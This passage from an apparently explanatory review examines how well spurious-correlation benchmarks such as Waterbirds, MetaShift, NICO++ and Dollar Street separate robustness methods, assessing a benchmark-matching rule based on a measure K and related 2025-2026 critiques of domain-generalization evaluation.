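| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% | Waterbirds, LISA |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% | Waterbirds, LISA |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% | Coloured MNIST, LISA |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% | MetaShift, ReSample |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | Citybirds, group reweighting |
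| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% | NICO++, focal loss |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% | |

Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, because both rules picked ReSample. On the other four, this approach beat the better of the two simpler rules by 0.1 to 1.1 points, which is within the sampling error of most worst-group scores. On MetaShift, it picked a method 7.7 points worse than ReSample, which is enough to put it behind ReSample on average.

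The advice breaks down for MetaShift because no valid benchmark has a K close to its 0.18. The nearest are Coloured MNIST, 0.62 away, and NICO++, 0.65 away, so following the rule means using handwritten digits as a guide to photographs of cats and dogs. The 1.9-point gain over group DRO on Waterbirds came from using Citybirds, which is nearly a copy of Waterbirds, and few practitioners will have a benchmark that similar to their own dataset.

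Group DRO, ReSample, group reweighting, CBLoss (a variant of reweighting) and LISA all use group labels to compensate for rare groups. Methods of this kind scored within a few points of one another in the large comparisons, so a rule for choosing among them can improve the result only slightly. Bell and colleagues also found that CRT, group reweighting, ReSample and group DRO combined high worst-group accuracy with low variation across benchmarks. This finding may be more useful to practitioners than the matching by K.

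Calculating K takes only two trained networks, while a search over 22 methods with 16 settings each takes 352 runs. But it requires group labels for the training set and enough labelled examples to evaluate the worst group. Anyone who has those can already train a network with ReSample and compare it directly with ERM. K also depends on the network, so someone using a vision transformer would have to recalculate it for the benchmarks too.

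Classifiers do worse on household objects from non-Western regions in Dollar Street, but the dataset's K is low, so Bell and colleagues question whether methods that target spurious correlations are a helpful way to reduce this bias. Changing the method improves the result only from 58.7% to 59.3%, which is consistent with their doubt. However, K could also be low because reweighting didn't remove a shortcut.

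### Related criticism from 2025 and 2026

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen et al. (2025) raised a similar complaint about benchmarks for domain generalization, where the test data come from new sources. They note that ERM often has the best accuracy on the new data, and that models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on the new data too. The second pattern should break down if the models rely on harmful shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and conclude that most of the leading datasets they audited don't seem to meet them.

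Their test compares many models, whereas the test for ERM failure compares the groups within one model. Waterbirds seems to pass both. Among the 78 networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on it with ERM, average accuracy had little relation to worst-group accuracy.

Pooling a benchmark's test images can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that mixing different kinds of test example can itself produce the close relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data. They developed a gradient-based method, OODSelect, to find coherent subsets of the test data. On ImageNetBG, small differences in accuracy between classes therefore don't rule out large failures on subsets that nobody has labelled.

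*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. In Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly between groups, which suits methods that use group information. In typical domain-generalization datasets, the shifts are subtler and involve many features, so the conditions for removing them are less well met. This explanation is an interpretation of earlier results, but it is consistent with the high K of CelebA and Waterbirds.

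The same paper's experiments on Coloured MNIST suggest that training set size also matters. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0% on test data where the link between colour and label had changed, compared with 82.0% for a network trained without colour. With 2,000 images, they scored 90.0% and 93.0%. How well a benchmark separates methods may therefore depend on how much of its data researchers use, which can't be determined from K or the dataset's name.

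Researchers still combine benchmarks that differ greatly by these measures. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which trains on copies of each photograph with generated backgrounds, reports worst-group accuracy side by side on Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++. Their K values are 1.32, 0.18 and −0.47, so only Waterbirds clearly measures reliance on spurious correlations, the problem the paper sets out to fix.
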